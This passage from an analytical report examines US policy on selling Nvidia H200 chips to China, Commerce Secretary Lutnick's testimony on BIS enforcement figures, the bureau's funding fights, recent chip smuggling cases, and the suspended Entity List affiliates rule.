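Moolenaar had asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026, the day the rule allowing the sales took effect. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips below 21,000 TPP (the measure of processing performance used in the AI Diffusion Rule) and below a limit on memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment.

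In April 2026, Lutnick told senators that the United States was not sending China its "best chips". This was narrowly true, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were better than the H200 and the administration still refused to sell them to China. But according to McGuire, the H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export to China.

At that point China had not received any. According to Legis1, Kessler told a House committee in July that Nvidia had shipped "a very small quantity", although BIS had approved about $10 billion in licenses. China was also holding up deliveries. In August it let in the first H200s for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance under the American licenses, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case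 import licenses*).

Sales then rose quickly, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and didn't explain why.

### The case for selling and the case against

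Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. Developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, which helps Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI, which doesn't argue for sales, considers this a realistic way for Huawei to become more competitive. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it had to go back to Nvidia's even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

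Opponents answer that computing power is the main thing China lacks. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Feith doubts that sales would make China less determined to replace American chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable export controls to push it, and he thinks selling it chips would only "subsidize" the effort.

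Much of this disagreement depends on whether a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip buys one fewer from Huawei. If Huawei could meet demand, American sales would take business from it and add less to China's computing power than if Huawei were already selling every chip it could make. In 2025 and 2026 Huawei was much closer to selling all it could make, since memory limited its production and Chinese companies complained of shortages. That favors opponents of the sales in the short run, even if Huawei made four times as many chips as Lutnick said.

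The argument about software is harder to judge, because the benefit to Huawei would take years to appear. China's behavior is some evidence for it. McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved the H200, which suggests that it also wanted Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips.

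## What did the testimony say about enforcement, and did BIS get the money for it?

Lutnick told senators how many convictions, arrests, indictments and detentions BIS had secured, but not over what period or how many involved AI chips. BIS's later figures suggest the period was roughly four months, and BIS lists no AI chip case among its convictions for that year. Congress gave the bureau $235 million for fiscal 2026, which was $44 million more than the year before but only about 40 percent of the increase the administration wanted. BIS has since brought much larger cases, including one over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Over the same period, the administration suspended one of its export rules as part of a trade truce with China.

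### The enforcement figures

The written statement from the Department of Commerce credits BIS and the Justice Department with 22 criminal convictions, 32 arrests and 38 indictments. It also lists 231 detentions "valued at more than $185,500,000" and 79 seizures worth more than $40 million. When Lutnick read this out, he described the detained goods as seized. According to Rev's transcript, he said "we've seized goods of $185.5 million" and mentioned "additional seizures" worth another $40 million.

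A detention is a temporary hold on a shipment while officials check whether it can legally leave the country. If it can, they release it. A seizure takes the goods away from their owner, often for good. By calling the detained goods seized, Lutnick made the value of seizures appear to be about $225 million instead of about $40 million.

Neither version gives a start date for the count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 65 convictions, 705 detentions and 232 seizures for the full year. Lutnick's figures are almost exactly a third of each, or about four months' work at a steady pace. That roughly matches the time between President Trump's inauguration and the hearing. However, BIS lists 29 sentencings in that time, compared with Lutnick's 22 convictions, though it may have counted convictions by the date of the verdict or plea.

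If the count did start at the inauguration, BIS was securing indictments slightly more slowly than in 2024. It reported 112 in 2024, which is about nine a month, while 38 in four and a half months is about eight a month. The pace picked up later, and the total for 2025 was 162.

Lutnick presented the figures as evidence that "new export controls" were protecting American technology. The convictions don't support this well. Of the 63 that BIS describes (courts sealed two others), 28 involved guns, ammunition or gun parts, mostly bound for Mexico and the Caribbean. Others involved aircraft parts for Russia, stolen night-vision equipment and drones for drug smugglers. None of the descriptions mentions AI chips. The closest case before the hearing was that of a man who got four months in prison over chipmaking equipment for a Chinese company. The closest after it was that of Cadence Design Systems,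 which sold chip design technology to a Chinese military university. BIS doesn't break down detentions or seizures by type of goods, so some of those could have been AI chips.

### Money withheld and money requested

Two Democrats complained about the department's current funding. Murray said Trump had illegally blocked emergency funds that paid for export controls and other things, and Van Hollen said the administration was withholding $200 million from the department. Neither asked Lutnick about the money for BIS, and he didn't bring it up.

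Congress had designated part of its 2025 spending as emergency funding, which doesn't count toward legal spending caps, but the president has to agree to the designation before agencies can use the money. In March 2025 Trump rejected the designation for 11 items worth nearly $3 billion. According to the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025), Congress had "improperly designated" them under a 2023 side deal with Democrats to get around the caps. Senator Patty Murray's office replied in *Senator Murray Statement on Trump’s Sweeping New Illegal Cuts* that a president must accept all of the emergency items or none.

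One of the blocked items was $20 million for BIS, or 10.5 percent of its budget. The others at Commerce were $100 million for weather satellites and radars, $50 million for trade promotion and enforcement, and $30 million for economic development. The four items total $200 million, so this is almost certainly the money Van Hollen meant. In March, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) had released a letter he signed about the BIS portion.

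BIS was also losing experienced people. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) reported that most of the bureau's senior leaders had been forced into "early retirement" in the administration's first two months, and that Kessler had reportedly told staff more cuts were possible.

For the following year, though, the administration wanted the largest budget increase in BIS's history, from $191 million to $303 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) assigns $106 million of the increase and 226 new posts to enforcement, and the other $6 million to engineers and technical staff. It says that each enforcement officer was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies. (The $122 million that Hill Heat listed is probably the increase in the defense-related part of the budget, which BIS puts at $121.8 million.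 The rest of the budget shrank.)

Kessler explained the request to a House subcommittee on 12 June. Axios reports that he planned to hire nearly 200 agents in the United States and increase the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30. These officers visit foreign buyers to check that the buyers are genuine and that the goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Its overseas officers did about 88 percent of them, or about 135 each if there were 12 officers.

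Lutnick spoke about enforcement again on 5 June, before the House subcommittee that funds his department. He wanted stricter enforcement against China, according to Jain's *Howard Lutnick Calls For Tougher Enforcement Of Export Restrictions On China*, which relays a Bloomberg story. He said the Chinese were "behind us" in AI but working with their government to overtake the United States.

### What Congress approved

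The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days after the House committee released its bill, the Senate committee that had heard Lutnick's testimony approved only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The Senate bill's $20 million increase equaled the amount Trump had withheld.

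The compromise was $235 million, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. Trump signed it into law on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), nearly four months into the fiscal year. By then the administration was preparing a larger request for fiscal 2027.

| | Before the increase | Requested for 2026 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
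| Enforcement unit's budget | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 12 | 30 | 25 | 65 |

The first column uses fiscal 2024 figures for budgets and posts and leaves out the later $20 million cut. The counts of officers abroad come from Kessler's testimony in June 2025 and July 2026 and may not cover exactly the same jobs. If they do, BIS got most of the overseas officers it wanted but less than a quarter of the other new enforcement posts.

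In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were still "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request also included $20 million for the BIS program that investigates imports and recommends tariffs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the full increase, arguing that smugglers had already moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Searches up to early December 2026 found no final figure for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October.

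### Do the agents pay for themselves?

In April 2026 Lutnick defended the new request by telling a House subcommittee that BIS agents stop companies from breaking the rules and then fine them, which brings in "way, way more revenue". Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports that the department wanted nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists.

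The totals for fiscal 2025 seem to support him. David Peters, the head of BIS's enforcement unit, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that the unit received $87 million that year and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

But two cases produced about $244 million of the roughly $279 million total. Cadence accounted for about $174 million, although BIS suspended half of the company's civil penalty until it paid its criminal fine. A court ordered one defendant in a case about helicopter parts in the Philippines to forfeit $70 million. The remaining cases account for about $35 million, well under half of what the unit cost.

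In another large case, in 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a listed Chinese company. So the unit may keep covering its costs. But 290 new agents wouldn't necessarily bring in money at the same rate, because one big settlement can outweigh years of ordinary cases. Smugglers who use shell companies may also have little money left to collect, and stopping the chips often matters most in those cases.

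Peters also told Congress that the law caps civil penalties at about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever is higher. He called this too little to deter violators and asked for higher penalties, which Congress could approve without adding staff.

### Chip smuggling cases since the hearing

The biggest AI chip case came in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The servers were made by Super Micro, an American company, and one of the three was a co-founder who had sat on its board. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The servers were worth about 11 times as much as all the goods in Lutnick's June 2025 figures.

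Peters also pointed to recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips. These cases are better evidence that BIS was pursuing AI chips than anything Lutnick told the Senate. But they are only charges, and the largest penalties BIS has imposed since the hearing involved chip design technology and manufacturing equipment.

BIS says enforcement was "far stronger" in 2025 than in 2024, with total penalties rising from $16 million to $324 million. The Volkov Law Group's *Episode 389 — Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement* also reports an increase in administrative enforcement but says 2025 was a slower year for criminal cases. Its count covers sanctions as well as export controls, which may be why it differs from BIS's. Because cases often slow down when a new administration takes office, the episode doesn't blame this one for the slowdown.

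### The Entity List and the trade truce

BIS can also restrict a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license that BIS usually refuses. It added 142 names in 2025, and on 30 September it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Without this "affiliates rule", a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

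The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the administration suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. In a letter to Trump published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2025), critics called the suspension a "concession to China" that would make it much harder to stop the diversion of American chips. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027.

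The Entity List also hadn't changed for eight months when Kessler asked Congress for more money in July 2026, according to Legis1. Members of both parties objected. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the use of export controls as a bargaining tool in trade talks. Huizenga, a Republican, asked about BIS guidance from 31 May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump* (Alper, 2026) reports that the same guidance had led Warren and Senator Andy Kim to call for Lutnick to testify.

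BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for sales to companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, most of them for Huawei and SMIC. Granting fewer licenses makes the list stricter for companies already on it, but doesn't affect a new front company that BIS hasn't listed.

### Whether money or policy was the tighter limit

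The shortage of money limited investigations. An agent with 26 open cases can't give much time to each, and following a shipment through several countries takes staff in those countries. BIS might have found more smuggling if Congress had approved its full funding request.

A lack of money doesn't explain the freeze on the Entity List. BIS added 142 names in a year when the White House had cut its budget. The additions stopped around November 2025, before Congress approved more money, and hadn't resumed by mid-July 2026, nearly six months after the larger budget became law. BIS had also already published the affiliates rule. Suspending it was a choice about trade with China that a bigger budget wouldn't have reversed. The effect on AI chips is probably smaller than on other goods, because the most advanced chips need a license for China whether or not the buyer is listed.

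Policy mattered more for AI chips in Southeast Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for large sales to Singapore from May 2025, but BIS chose not to enforce it and didn't require licenses for the country again until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters could generally send chips to a buyer in Singapore without a license, unless they knew that the buyer was Chinese-owned or that the chips were going on to China. Agents had to discover any diversion themselves, often after the chips had left. US officials suspect that chips were diverted this way through the Singapore company Megaspeed, though they haven't shown that the AI Diffusion Rule would have prevented it.

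Some critics blame Lutnick personally. They asked whether his ties to Chinese companies and to Huang had contributed to weak oversight of Nvidia's sales, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*, a 12 November 2026 story whose headline attributes that charge to critics. The story also reports that Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank Lutnick ran before joining the government, had held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock. Those connections raise a question about conflicts of interest, but they don't establish that he delayed a case or a rule.
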